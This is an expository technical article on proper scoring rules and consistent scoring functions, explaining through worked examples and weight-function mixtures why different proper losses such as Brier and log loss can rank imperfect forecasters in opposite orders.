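# How equally proper losses can rank imperfect models in opposite orders

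## Proper losses, consistent scoring functions and misspecified models

A proper loss scores probability forecasts so that a forecaster does best, on average, by reporting the true probabilities. Infinitely many losses are proper. They all rank the perfect forecaster first, but two of them can rank the same pair of imperfect forecasters in opposite orders.

The subject began in weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, remarked that meteorologists had been arguing about how to verify forecasts for more than half a century, largely because they could not agree on a scale of goodness. There is still no single agreed scale. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, mention two public forecasting platforms that use different proper rules. Good Judgment Open grades its forecasters by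 the squared error that Brier proposed, while Metaculus uses a logarithmic score.

### Losses and propriety

A probability forecast assigns a probability to each possible outcome, say 70% to rain and 30% to a dry day. A loss (many authors write "score") is a number that depends on the forecast and on what then happened, with lower numbers for better forecasts. A single day proves little, so the theory works with the expected loss, which is the average loss over outcomes drawn from the true probabilities. Write S(P, Q) for the expected loss of the forecast P when the truth is Q. The loss is proper if

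S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q) for every P and Q,

and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when P = Q. Waghmare and Ziegel credit the first clear statement of this condition, in 1956, to John McCarthy, better known as the designer of the programming language Lisp.

The table lists three common strictly proper losses for a yes/no event, using rain as the example. Here p is the forecast probability of rain, y is 1 if it rains and 0 if it does not, and p(y) is the forecast probability of the actual outcome. The last two columns show the loss for a forecast of 70%.

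| Loss | Formula | It rains | It stays dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | −log p(y) | 0.357 | 1.204 |
| Brier score | (p − y)² | 0.090 | 0.490 |
| Spherical loss | 1 − p(y) / √(p² + (1 − p)²) | 0.081 | 0.606 |

Log loss is also called cross-entropy or negative log-likelihood. Fitting a model by minimising it is maximum likelihood estimation, and it is the usual loss for training language models. A forecaster who gives probability zero to something that then happens gets an infinite log loss, whereas the worst possible Brier score is 1. With more than two outcomes, the Brier score becomes a sum of squared differences, one for each outcome. For a yes/no event, that sum is twice the figure in the table, but multiplying a loss by a positive constant doesn't change any ranking, and neither does adding a term that depends only on the outcome. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*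 (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) treats scores as rewards, so its formulas have the opposite sign from those here.

Propriety is easy to check for the Brier score. If the true probability of rain is q, the expected loss of stating p is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p².

The derivative of the expected loss with respect to p is −2q(1 − p) + 2(1 − q)p, which simplifies to 2(p − q). This is negative when p < q and positive when p > q, so the expected loss falls until p reaches q and rises afterwards. The forecaster therefore minimizes the expected loss only by honestly reporting p = q.

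Some losses look sensible but are not proper. One example is one minus the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. If the forecast is p and the true probability is q, the expected loss is q + p(1 − 2q). This is a straight line in p, so its minimum is at 0 or 1, and a forecaster who believes that the chance of rain is 70% would do best to announce 100%. Gneiting and Raftery point out that this linear score is improper despite its intuitive appeal. A rule that only checks whether the outcome forecast as more likely came true is proper, because no forecast has a lower expected loss than the true probability. It is not strictly proper, because forecasts of 51% and 99% always receive the same score.

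For a numerical outcome such as tomorrow's temperature, the forecast is a whole distribution, which its cumulative function F describes: F(z) is the stated probability that the temperature will be z or less. The standard loss in meteorology is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz,

where 1{y ≤ z} equals 1 if the outcome y turns out to be at or below z and 0 otherwise. For each threshold z the integrand is the Brier score of the yes/no forecast "the temperature will not exceed z", and the integral adds these up over all thresholds. The result is in degrees, and if the forecaster names one temperature with certainty it reduces to the absolute error.

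### Forecasts of a single number

Many forecasters report a single number rather than a distribution. For these forecasts, the counterpart of propriety is consistency. A scoring function is consistent for the mean if no other number has a lower expected loss than the mean of the true distribution. Consistency for the median or any other feature is defined the same way.

*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) uses a simulation to show what goes wrong when the loss and the requested feature do not match. Three forecasters predict a volatile asset value 100,000 times. The "statistician" knows the data-generating process and reports the true mean each day, the "optimist" always predicts 5, and the "pessimist" always predicts 0.05. Under squared error the statistician wins easily, scoring 5.07 against 22.73 for the optimist and 7.61 for the pessimist. Under absolute error the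 pessimist narrowly beats the statistician, 0.96 to 0.97. This happens because absolute error is consistent for the median, which is less than half the mean in this skewed distribution, and the statistician reported the mean.

That kind of reversal has a cure, which is to name the feature and use a loss consistent for it. The puzzle of equally proper losses is what remains after the cure, because naming the feature still leaves an infinite choice. Leonard Savage showed in 1971 that, under mild smoothness conditions, the scoring functions consistent for the mean are exactly those of the form

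S(x, y) = f(y) − f(x) − f′(x)(y − x),

where x is the forecast, y the outcome and f a convex function, meaning one whose graph never dips below any of its tangents. Geometrically, S(x, y) is the height of the curve at y above the tangent drawn at x.

Forecasting the mean minimizes the expected loss. If the outcome has mean m, the expected loss of the forecast x is the average of f(y), minus f(x), minus f′(x)(m − x). The expected loss of forecasting m is the average of f(y), minus f(m). The first exceeds the second by f(m) − f(x) − f′(x)(m − x). This is again the height of a convex curve above one of its tangents, so it is never negative. If f is strictly convex, the excess is zero only when x = m.

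Taking f(t) = t² gives y² − x² − 2x(y − x) = (y − x)², the ordinary squared error. Taking f(t) = −log t, for quantities that are always positive, gives y/x − log(y/x) − 1, a loss that economists use for forecasts of market volatility. This loss is far from symmetric, since forecasting 1 when the outcome is 2 gives a loss of 0.31, while forecasting 2 when the outcome is 1 gives 0.19. The mean is still the best report despite this asymmetry, so a forecaster does not benefit from raising the forecast above it. Savage also proved that squared error is the only symmetric member of the family, up to a constant multiple.

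This also applies to yes/no events, because the probability of rain is the mean of a variable that is 1 when it rains and 0 when it does not. The formula gives the Brier score when f(t) = t² and log loss when f(t) = t log t + (1 − t) log(1 − t). Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, see no obvious reason to favour any one member of the family, and they break each member into simpler elementary scores.

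### Regret

A forecaster's regret is the expected loss of its forecast minus the expected loss of the true distribution, which is unavoidable because the outcome is uncertain even when the true probabilities are known. Statisticians usually call regret the divergence. The subtracted term depends only on the truth, so ranking forecasters by regret gives the same order as ranking them by expected loss.

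For the Brier score, the expected loss of stating p multiplies out to q − 2pq + p². The truth has an expected loss of q − q². The difference is

(p − q)²,

the squared distance between the stated and the true probability. For log loss the same subtraction gives

q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)),

which is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure in information theory of how far one distribution lies from another. The CRPS has as its regret the squared gap between the two cumulative functions, integrated over all thresholds. The spherical loss measures an angle. Draw the forecast as an arrow to the point (p, 1 − p) and the truth as an arrow to (q, 1 − q); the regret is the length of the second arrow times one minus the cosine of the angle between them.

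Each proper loss measures distance from the truth in its own way. These distances are all zero at the truth but can differ considerably elsewhere. A forecaster who states 40% when the true probability is 50% has a Brier regret of 0.01, and so does one who states 1% when it is 11%. Their log-loss regrets are 0.020 and 0.169, about eight times as large for the second forecaster.

### How real forecasters fall short

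The choice of proper loss would not matter much if some forecaster always reported the truth, but Ehm and colleagues observe that real forecasts are hardly ever ideal. In *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts*, Patton (2019) distinguishes three reasons why a ranking can depend on the loss, any one of which can be enough.

The first is misspecification. A statistical model is a family of possible forecasts, one for each setting of its parameters, and it is misspecified if no setting reproduces the truth. In one of Patton's examples, the outcome is the square of some input plus noise, and the forecaster fits a straight line. More data will make the estimate of the best line more precise, but no straight line can reproduce the quadratic relationship.

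Estimation error from a limited sample can spoil a forecast even when the model family is correct. Patton simulates a series in which each value depends on the previous five. A model with all five lags has the correct form, but a forecaster with only 36 months of data must estimate six coefficients. A rival model with two lags omits three useful ones but has only three coefficients to estimate, so it is not obvious in advance which model will forecast better.

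A forecast can also be imperfect because it uses only partial information. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) calls a forecast ideal relative to an information set if it makes the best possible use of that information. In the paper's simulation, one forecaster observes a signal that accounts for a third of the variance of the outcome, and another knows only the long-run distribution. Both forecasts are ideal relative to what each forecaster knows, but their mean squared errors are 0.67 and 0.99, respectively. These information sets are nested, since the first forecaster knows everything the second does and more. Two analysts with different proprietary data have information sets that are not nested, because each knows something the other doesn't.

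Calibration is separate from all three. A forecaster is calibrated if events given probability p happen a fraction p of the time. Both of the forecasters just described pass the version of this test for whole distributions, so a forecaster can be calibrated and still know rather little. Suppose that half of all days carry a 90% chance of rain and the other half a 10% chance. A forecaster who says 50% every day is perfectly calibrated. A second forecaster, who can tell the two kinds of day apart but exaggerates by saying 99% and 1%, is miscalibrated but still has a lower expected Brier score (0.098 against 0.25) and a lower expected log loss (0.47 against 0.69). The constant forecast of 50% lacks sharpness, which is the concentration of the forecasts themselves, and a proper loss combines calibration and sharpness in a single number.

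### Rankings in expectation and rankings in a sample

An evaluator cannot observe expected loss and instead averages the losses over the available cases, so chance alone can give the worse forecaster the lower average. Suppose the chance of rain is 70% every day, and one forecaster always says 70% while another always says 80%. The first has the lower expected Brier score, by 0.01. Over ten days, the second has the lower average score whenever it rains on eight or more of them, which happens 38% of the time. Over a thousand days, the probability that the second scores better is below one in a thousand.

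Reversals of that sort arise from limited sample size, and statisticians have tests for them. Patton excludes them by stating every ranking in population, that is, as it would stand with unlimited data. But Waghmare and Ziegel note that different proper losses will order imperfect forecasters differently even with an infinite amount of data.

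## How two proper losses come to prefer different models

Suppose that an event has a true probability of 10%. Forecaster A says 1% and forecaster B says 20%. A is off by 9 percentage points and B by 10, so A has the lower Brier regret, 0.0081 against 0.0100. For log loss, A's regret is

0.1 log(0.1/0.01) + 0.9 log(0.9/0.99) ≈ 0.144,

and the same calculation gives B about 0.037. Now B wins, by a factor of nearly four.

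Explaining the disagreement requires a description that covers every proper loss. An explanation based on ratios would fit log loss, since A's forecast is a tenth of the truth while B's is only double it, but it wouldn't tell us how a third proper loss would rank the models. The formula for the spherical loss also contains a ratio, yet A does better under it, with a regret of 0.0046 against B's 0.0082.

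### Elementary scores

Each winter evening a council decides whether to salt a road. Salting costs £2,000, and ice on an unsalted road does £10,000 of damage on average, so salting pays if the chance of ice is above 20%, the ratio of the cost to the damage. We call this ratio t and scale the amounts so that the damage is 1 and salting costs t. A council that trusts a forecast p salts the road when p exceeds t.

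The council can go wrong in two ways. If it salts and no ice forms, it has wasted t. If it does not salt and ice forms, it loses 1, but protection would have cost t anyway, so the mistake costs 1 − t. The elementary score is the cost of the mistake:

- S_t(p, y) = t if p > t and y = 0;
- S_t(p, y) = 1 − t if p ≤ t and y = 1;
- S_t(p, y) = 0 otherwise.

Each elementary score is proper, because a council that knows the true probability makes the best decision on average. It is not strictly proper, because every forecast on the same side of t leads to the same decision. At t = ½ the two mistakes are equally bad, and the score is half the error rate of a forecaster who always names the more likely outcome.

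Under mild technical conditions, and apart from terms that depend only on the outcome, every proper loss for a yes/no event is a weighted mixture of elementary scores:

S(p, y) = ∫ S_t(p, y) w(t) dt,

where t runs from 0 to 1 and the weight function w(t) is never negative. Conversely, every such mixture is proper. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) traces the result to a 1966 paper by Shuford, Albert and Massengill, and Schervish gave its most general form in *A general method for comparing probability assessors* (1989). The mixture is strictly proper exactly when every interval of thresholds, however short, carries some weight.

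The Brier score has the constant weight w(t) = 2. If the event does not happen, each threshold t below p contributes t before weighting, and the integral of 2t from 0 to p is p². If it does happen, each threshold from p upwards contributes 1 − t, and the integral of 2(1 − t) from p to 1 is (1 − p)². Log loss has the weight w(t) = 1/(t(1 − t)). Its loss is the integral of 1/(1 − t) from 0 to p, or −log(1 − p), if the event does not happen, and the integral of 1/t from p to 1, or −log p, if it does.

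### Regret as a sum over thresholds

For smooth losses a short calculation shows where the weight function comes from. Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, look at how the loss changes as the forecast rises. Let a(p) be the slope of the loss when the event does not happen and b(p) the slope when it does. If the true probability is q, the expected loss has the slope

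q b(p) + (1 − q) a(p).

In a proper loss this slope must be zero at p = q, whatever q is. So q b(q) = −(1 − q) a(q) for every q. Writing w(q) for a(q)/q turns the two slopes into a(p) = p w(p) and b(p) = −(1 − p) w(p), and the slope of the expected loss becomes

(p − q) w(p).

Adding up the slope from the truth to the forecast gives the regret:

regret = ∫ |t − q| w(t) dt, over the thresholds t between q and p.

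The formula also makes sense in terms of decisions. A threshold outside the interval between forecast and truth contributes nothing, because the forecast still leads to the right decision. A threshold inside the interval contributes its distance from the truth. For example, a council with t = 0.15 that relies on B's forecast of 20% salts the road. If the truth is 10%, its expected score is 0.9 × 0.15 = 0.135, whereas leaving the road alone would have given 0.1 × 0.85 = 0.085. The difference is 0.05, the distance from 0.10 to 0.15.

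So all of A's regret comes from thresholds between 1% and 10%, and all of B's comes from thresholds between 10% and 20%. The two forecasters mislead different decision-makers, and the loss determines how much weight each decision-maker gets. For three common losses, the table gives the weight function listed in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance* (Henzi and Ziegel, 2022), its values at three thresholds, and the regrets in the example.

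| Loss | Weight w(t) | At 1% | At 10% | At 50% | Regret of A | Regret of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.0081 | 0.0100 |
| Log | 1/(t(1 − t)) | 101 | 11.1 | 4 | 0.144 | 0.037 |
| Spherical | (2t² − 2t + 1)^(−3/2) | 1.03 | 1.35 | 2.83 | 0.0046 | 0.0082 |

For the Brier score, the integral of 2(0.10 − t) from 0.01 to 0.10 is 0.09², and the integral of 2(t − 0.10) from 0.10 to 0.20 is 0.10², as before. For log loss, the thresholds between 1% and 2% alone contribute 0.060 to A's regret, which is more than B's entire regret. Under the Brier score, the same thresholds contribute 0.0017, about a fifth of A's total.

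The log weight grows without limit as the threshold approaches 0 or 1, and its total is infinite. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), which compares rules for combining probability forecasts, uses this weight to express a shortfall in a betting game as a weighted sum of decision losses over all thresholds. It adds that the Brier score, which weights all thresholds equally, can rank the rules differently.

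Henzi and Ziegel also work out that two forecasts tie when the true probability equals the average threshold between them, weighted by w. For forecasts of 1% and 20%, that average is 10.5% under the Brier score, 6.6% under log loss and 11.4% under the spherical loss. The 1% forecast has the lower regret when the true probability is below the tie point, and the 20% forecast does when it is above. The Brier score and log loss therefore disagree about A and B whenever the true probability is between 6.6% and 10.5%. A suitable choice of weights can put the tie point anywhere between the two forecasts, so if the true probability lies strictly between them, each forecast has the lower regret under some proper loss.

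### Errors on the same side

Now suppose B forecasts 20% and a third forecaster 30%, with the truth still at 10%. B's regret covers the thresholds from 10% to 20%, and the third forecaster's covers those plus the ones from 20% to 30%. Since no weight is negative, B does at least as well under every proper loss, and strictly better under every strictly proper one. So for a single event, two proper losses can rank a pair of forecasters in opposite orders only if one forecast is too high and the other too low.

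A loss is order-sensitive if, of two forecasts on the same side of the truth, the nearer one never has the higher expected loss. This is more than the definition of propriety requires. Fissler and Ziegel (2018) point out in *Order-Sensitivity and Equivariance of Scoring Functions* that strict consistency on its own only justifies comparing two forecasts when one of them is the true value. For features that are a single number, such as a mean or a quantile, order sensitivity follows from strict consistency under weak conditions. The mode, the most probable value, is an exception. When a forecast consists of several numbers, "the same side" no longer has one obvious meaning, and Fissler and Ziegel study three versions of the property.

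Over many events, two proper losses can rank forecasters in opposite orders even when all the errors are in the same direction. Suppose that the chance of rain is 50% on half of all days and 11% on the other half. Forecaster C says 38% on the first kind of day and is exactly right on the second. Forecaster D is exactly right on the first kind and says 1% on the second. Both err only by being too low, and on any given day one of them is perfect, so all strictly proper losses agree about that day. Averaged over all days, however, D has the lower Brier regret (0.0050 against 0.0072), while C has the lower regret under log loss (0.015 against 0.084). This is because D's errors span thresholds between 1% and 11%, where the log weight is high, while C's span thresholds between 38% and 50%, where the log weight is close to its minimum of 4.

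At each threshold, a forecaster's bad decisions have some average cost over events, and a proper loss adds up these average costs using its own weights. A Murphy diagram plots average cost against threshold, giving each forecaster a curve that stays the same whichever loss the evaluator picks. If two forecasters' curves cross, some weights rank one forecaster first and some rank the other first.

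Will the disagreement go away as forecasters improve? For a single event it largely does. Buja and colleagues show that for a forecast close to the truth the regret is approximately

½ w(q)(p − q)².

Two forecasts of the same event share the factor w(q), so when their errors are small, every smooth, strictly proper loss ranks them by squared distance, apart from near-ties. The factor can vary between events. Log loss has a weight of 4 at 50% and 10.2 at 11%, so a small error on an 11% day adds about two and a half times as much to the log loss as an equal error on a 50% day. The Brier score weights both errors equally. The two losses can therefore rank two very accurate forecasters in opposite orders if the forecasters' errors occur in different probability ranges.

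### Forecasts of numbers

The mechanism also applies beyond yes/no events. Ehm and colleagues prove similar mixture theorems for forecasts of means and quantiles. For the mean, they consider an investor who can pay a fixed amount t for an uncertain future revenue y, and who buys if the forecast x exceeds t. The elementary score is the money that a wrong decision costs compared with perfect foresight. It equals |y − t| if t lies between x and y, and zero otherwise. For a quantile, the decision is a bet on whether the outcome will exceed t, and a wrong decision costs a fixed amount, however far the outcome is from t.

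For losses in Savage's form, the weight function is the second derivative of the convex function f. Squared error, with f(t) = t², has the constant weight 2. The loss that economists use for volatility forecasts, with f(t) = −log t, has the weight 1/t², which is large for small thresholds. If the true mean is 2, a forecast of 1 has lower regret than a forecast of 3.1 under squared error, 1.00 against 1.21. Under the volatility loss, their regrets are 0.31 and 0.08, so the forecast of 3.1 ranks first.

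### Only rescaled losses always agree

Two proper losses whose weight functions are not proportional will rank some pair of forecasts in opposite orders for some true probability. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, prove that if two smooth, strictly proper scores rank every pair of forecasts the same way for every true probability, then one is a positive multiple of the other plus a term that depends only on the outcome.

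Their proof compares the convex functions behind the two scores, but a shorter proof uses the tie points. If the ratio of the two weight functions is not constant, it steadily rises or steadily falls on some interval. With one forecast at each end of that interval, one loss puts relatively more weight on the upper thresholds, so its tie point, which is the weighted average of the thresholds, is higher. At any true probability between the two tie points, the losses rank the forecasts in opposite orders.

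The ratio of the Brier score's weight to log loss's weight is 2t(1 − t), which rises until t = ½ and then falls. So for any two different forecasts below 50%, there is a range of true probabilities at which log loss ranks the higher forecast first and the Brier score ranks the lower one first. For forecasts above 50%, the two rankings are reversed.

Witkowski and colleagues also give an example with the spherical score, where higher is better. The true probability is 70%, and the forecasts are 90% and 51%. The 51% forecast has the lower Brier regret, 0.036 against 0.040, but the 90% forecast has the higher expected spherical score, 0.73 against 0.71.

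They use the equivalence result to study contests with a single prize. Giving the prize to whoever has the best score tempts forecasters to exaggerate, so Witkowski and colleagues propose a lottery in which a better score gives a better chance of winning. With one event and two forecasters, a contest must be such a lottery, based on some bounded proper score, if it rewards honesty, applies the same rules to both entrants and has odds that change smoothly with their forecasts. By the equivalence result, the more accurate forecaster always has the better odds only if the organiser measures accuracy with that same score, up to rescaling. Log loss is unbounded, so no such contest can always give better odds to the forecaster with the lower log loss.

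### The beta family

Buja and colleagues place most of the common losses in one family with two parameters, α and β. The weights have the shape of the beta distribution, a standard distribution for quantities between 0 and 1:

w(t) = t^(α − 1) (1 − t)^(β − 1).

Setting both parameters to 1 gives half the Brier score, and setting both to 0 gives log loss. Setting both to −½ gives a loss with even more weight at the extremes. Buja and colleagues derive this loss from boosting, a machine-learning method that adds up many simple classifiers. As both parameters grow, the weight concentrates around t = ½ and the loss, suitably rescaled, approaches the plain error rate.

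In the earlier example, A predicted 1% and B predicted 20% when the true probability was 10%. The next table shows A's regret as a multiple of B's for several members of the family.

| α = β | Loss | Regret of A ÷ regret of B |
|---|---|---|
| −½ | Boosting loss | 9.7 |
| 0 | Log loss | 3.9 |
| ½ | Between log loss and Brier | 1.7 |
| 1 | Brier score | 0.81 |
| 2 | Between Brier and the error rate | 0.22 |

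The ratio falls steadily as weight moves from the extremes to the middle, and the better-scoring forecast changes somewhere between ½ and 1. The two forecasts stay the same, but B goes from scoring better by a factor of almost ten to scoring worse by a factor of more than four.

Unequal parameters shift the weight to one side. With α = 1 and β = 3, the average threshold is α/(α + β), or 25%. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) also includes in the family the H-measure, which Hand proposed for comparing classifiers. The spherical loss is not a member because its weight has a different form. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) applies beta-family scores to the probabilities that AI agents state at each step of a task, and treats α and β as choices about how heavily to penalize different mistakes.

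A family like this also helps explain why some researchers have found that the choice of loss hardly matters. Merkle and Steyvers observe in *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule* that such findings are usually based on a few popular rules, and that conclusions vary greatly across a wider range of rules.

### Which errors cost more

Savage remarked that any reason to prefer one proper loss over another must come from how real forecasters depart from the ideal. Machete (2012) follows this up in *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* by comparing forecasts with equal and opposite errors.

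Suppose an event has a true probability of 80%, and two models forecast 70% and 90%. Both forecasts have a Brier regret of 0.01. Under log loss, the regrets are 0.026 for the 70% forecast and 0.044 for the 90% forecast, so the more cautious forecast scores better. Under the spherical loss, they are 0.0105 and 0.0074, so the more confident forecast scores better. Machete proves that this pattern holds for yes/no events in general, provided that the true probability is not exactly 50% and neither forecast reaches 0% or 100%. The pattern arises because the log loss's weight function rises towards 0 and 1, which penalizes overconfidence more, while the spherical loss's weight function peaks at 50%, which penalizes excessive caution more.

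Machete extends the comparison to forecasts of a whole distribution. Suppose the true density is at least as high at every point left of zero as at the mirror-image point on the right. One forecast moves some of this density from right to left, making the likelier side even likelier, and the other moves the same amount from left to right. The first forecast is therefore less uncertain. Log loss again ranks the more uncertain forecast first, while the spherical loss ranks the less uncertain one first. The CRPS and the quadratic score, a version of the Brier score for densities, give both forecasts the same expected loss.

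Machete concludes that choosing a loss amounts to choosing which departures from the truth to prefer. For inflation forecasts, Machete recommends the spherical loss because overstating the risk of extreme inflation could set off panic buying.

Exact mirror images are rare in practice, but the asymmetry also affects unequal errors. When the truth is 10%, any forecast above 0% and below 10% has a lower Brier regret than B's 20%. To beat B under log loss, a forecast below 10% must be at least about 3.8%. When two forecasts err on the same side, order sensitivity means that every strictly proper loss prefers the one closer to the truth, so log loss does not reward vagueness for its own sake. For example, if the truth is 90% and two forecasters say 60% and 70%, both are too cautious, and 70% wins under log loss and every other strictly proper loss.

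## When the ranking depends on the loss and when it cannot

Two forecasters can both fall well short of the truth and still finish in the same order under every proper loss. Patton proves that this must happen for forecasts of a mean under the following conditions:

- Each forecaster's model is correctly specified, given what that forecaster knows.
- There is no estimation error.
- The information is nested, and the extra information changes the forecast.

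The forecaster with the lower mean squared error then also has the lower expected loss under every other strictly consistent scoring function for the mean. If any one condition fails, the order may depend on the scoring function. The theorem has counterparts for forecasts of a quantile and of a whole distribution. In the counterpart for whole distributions, all strictly proper losses give the same ranking.

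### Why extra information wins under every loss

*The role of the information set for forecasting* (Holzmann and Eulert, 2014) proves that if two forecasters make the best possible use of what they see, and one sees everything the other does and more, no consistent loss can rank the less informed forecaster ahead. Suppose one forecaster sees only a barometer, and another sees the barometer and a satellite image. Consistency means that, given what the second forecaster knows on any evening, no number has a lower expected loss than the second forecaster's own. The first forecaster's number is one of the alternatives, because anyone who sees the barometer can work it out. Its expected loss that evening therefore cannot be lower, and averaging over all evenings preserves the inequality. If the loss is strictly consistent, the two forecasters tie only when their forecasts always coincide.

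The argument never uses the formula of the loss, so it covers all consistent losses. The same reasoning works for whole distributions and proper losses. Patton's theorem follows almost directly. When the information is nested and the models are perfect, the forecaster with the lower mean squared error has more information and therefore ranks first under every consistent loss.

A forecaster with more information may still give the same forecast. In an example by Holzmann and Eulert, a coin decides whether the outcome comes from a narrow or a wide normal distribution, and the wide one is shifted so that both share a quantile, such as the 5% quantile. Forecasters asked for that quantile give the same answer whether or not they see the coin, so they tie. If they must forecast the whole distribution, the one who sees the coin wins under every strictly proper loss.

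Patton illustrates the theorem with the five-lag series from the earlier example of estimation error:

Yₜ = 1 + 0.8Yₜ₋₁ + 0.3Yₜ₋₂ − 0.5Yₜ₋₃ + 0.2Yₜ₋₄ + 0.1Yₜ₋₅ + noise,

where the noise is standard normal. One forecaster uses only the latest value, another the latest two and another all five, each with the best possible coefficients. Their mean squared errors are 1.21, 1.18 and 1.00, and every loss that Patton tries puts them in this order. The model with one lag leaves out useful data, but it counts as correctly specified because it gives the true mean for someone who has seen only the latest value.

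### Dropping one condition at a time

Patton looks for reversals using a family of losses with one shape parameter, a. These losses have Savage's form with f(t) = (2/a²)e^(at), so their weight function is 2e^(at). When a is close to zero, the weight is almost constant and the loss is almost squared error. The loss puts more weight on high thresholds when a is positive and on low thresholds when a is negative.

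Misspecification can make the ranking depend on the loss. For the same five-lag series, Patton compares a random walk forecast, which repeats the latest value, with the average of the latest two values. Neither rule needs any estimation and their information sets are nested, but neither gives the true mean. The random walk has the lower mean squared error, 1.31 against 1.34, but the average has the lower expected loss once a is more than about 0.39 from zero in either direction. Both rules exaggerate deviations from the long-run mean, the random walk slightly more. When the random walk forecasts a value one unit above the long-run mean, the next value is on average only 0.85 units above it, compared with 0.88 for the two-period average. Losses that put extra weight on extreme thresholds penalize this exaggeration more.

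Estimation error can also make the ranking depend on the loss. When the forecasters must estimate the two-lag and five-lag models from the latest 36 observations, the five-lag model does better under squared error and similar losses, but the two-lag model does better when a is more than about 0.4 from zero.

A loss with a = 0.4 gives only modestly more weight to high thresholds. The series has a standard deviation of about 2.1, so this loss gives a threshold one standard deviation above the mean about 2.3 times the weight of a threshold at the mean. By comparison, log loss gives a threshold of 1% nine times the weight of one at 10%. The modest difference in weight was enough to reverse the order of the random walk and the two-period average because they were only about 2% apart.

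The last condition is nested information. Patton builds an outcome from a local shock of +1 or −1 with equal probability, a crisis that lowers the outcome by 5 and occurs 5% of the time, and standard normal noise. Two forecasters each use their information perfectly. The local forecaster sees only the local shock and forecasts 0.75 or −1.25. The crisis forecaster sees only whether there is a crisis and forecasts −5 or 0.

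The crisis forecaster has the lower mean squared error, 2.00 against 2.19, and also has the lower loss for every negative *a*. The local forecaster has the lower loss once *a* exceeds about 0.12. Knowing about a crisis matters for decisions with thresholds between −5 and 0, and the loss gives these decisions less weight as *a* rises.

Patton also runs simulations that imitate economic data. In one, the series is almost a random walk, much like inflation or long-term bond yields, and Patton compares a correctly specified five-lag model, estimated from 100 observations, with the simple but misspecified random walk rule. This time the random walk rule ranks higher under squared error, and the five-lag model ranks higher when a is more than about 0.5 from zero. So the correctly specified model does not always rank higher under squared error. Patton also finds reversals in real inflation surveys.

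### Quantiles and whole distributions

Patton simulates daily stock returns to compare two forecasters of quantiles. One knows how the mean return changes from day to day but treats volatility as constant, and the other knows how volatility changes but treats the mean as constant. For the 5% quantile, the forecaster who knows the volatility ranks first under every loss in the family that Patton tries. For the 25% quantile, the ranking depends on the loss, and it reverses close to the standard loss for quantiles.

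Economists often report both mean squared error and mean absolute error. If the outcome has a symmetric distribution, its mean and median coincide, so the same forecast minimizes both losses in expectation. Patton shows that, in this case, the two losses also rank forecasters in the same order if the three ideal conditions hold, but may not if one of them fails.

To compare forecasts of whole distributions, Patton simulates returns with a long left tail. One forecaster assumes a normal distribution and estimates its variance from the last 100 days. The other uses the empirical distribution of the last 100 returns, which captures the skew but is noisier. The loss is a weighted CRPS, which multiplies the squared gap at each threshold by a weight. The table gives the average loss of the normal forecast minus that of the empirical forecast, so a positive number means the empirical forecast did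 better.

| Where the weight lies | Difference in average loss | Better forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly the left tail | 0.51 | Empirical |
| Equal everywhere | −0.53 | Normal |
| Mostly the right tail | −1.62 | Normal |

The order changes about a quarter of the way from left-tail to right-tail weighting. All of these losses are strictly proper, and someone worried about large falls in price would have good reason to choose the one that ranks the models differently from the ordinary CRPS.

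### Two calibrated forecasters

The local and crisis forecasters are both calibrated for the mean, meaning that whenever either one forecasts a number, outcomes average that number. So calibration does not prevent reversals. A simpler example with a yes/no event shows why.

Suppose it rains on half of all days. A generalist forecaster always has some evidence, and gives a 20% chance of rain on half of the days and 80% on the other half. A specialist knows for certain whether it will rain on 32% of days, and forecasts 0% on half of these and 100% on the other half. On the remaining days, the specialist knows nothing and forecasts 50%. Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated.

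A calibrated forecast of p has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p), so the generalist scores 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.160 and the specialist scores 0.68 × 0.25 = 0.170. The expected log loss of such a forecast is −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), which averages 0.500 for the generalist and 0.68 × 0.693 = 0.471 for the specialist. The generalist therefore ranks ahead of the specialist under the Brier score but behind it under log loss.

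Which model serves a decision-maker better depends on their threshold. For any threshold t between 20% and 80%, the generalist's average elementary score is 0.10, and the specialist's is 0.34 times t or 1 − t, whichever is smaller. The council that salts its road at a threshold of 20% would do better with the specialist, at 0.068 against 0.10, while a decision-maker with a threshold of 50% would do better with the generalist, at 0.10 against 0.17. The two scores cross at thresholds of about 29% and 71%, and log loss puts enough weight outside that range for the specialist to win.

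Each forecaster must know something the other doesn't, because otherwise one of them would win under every proper loss. Of Patton's conditions, only nested information fails here.

### The Blackwell order

Nested information is enough to make all proper losses agree on a ranking, but it isn't necessary. For calibrated forecasters, the exact condition is Blackwell dominance, which goes back to the statistician David Blackwell's 1951 work on comparing experiments. As Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction*, one forecaster dominates another if someone who sees only the first one's forecasts could imitate the second's by adding random noise. Equivalently, whatever the decision, people do at least as well with the first forecaster as with the second.

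For example, a perfect forecaster dominates the generalist. Someone with the perfect forecasts can imitate the generalist by announcing 80% with probability 0.8 and 20% otherwise when the forecast is rain, and 20% with probability 0.8 and 80% otherwise when the forecast is dry. It then rains on 80% of the days with an announcement of 80%, as it does for the generalist.

Neither the generalist's forecasts nor the specialist's can be reproduced by adding noise to the other's. Adding noise to the generalist's forecasts can only mix its two groups of days, so it never produces a group on which rain is certain. Reproducing the generalist's forecasts from the specialist's would require picking out half of all days with rain on 80% of them. The rainiest half that the specialist's forecasts can pick out combines the 16% of days on which rain is certain with another 34% of all days, drawn from the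 uncertain ones. It rains on only 66% of that half.

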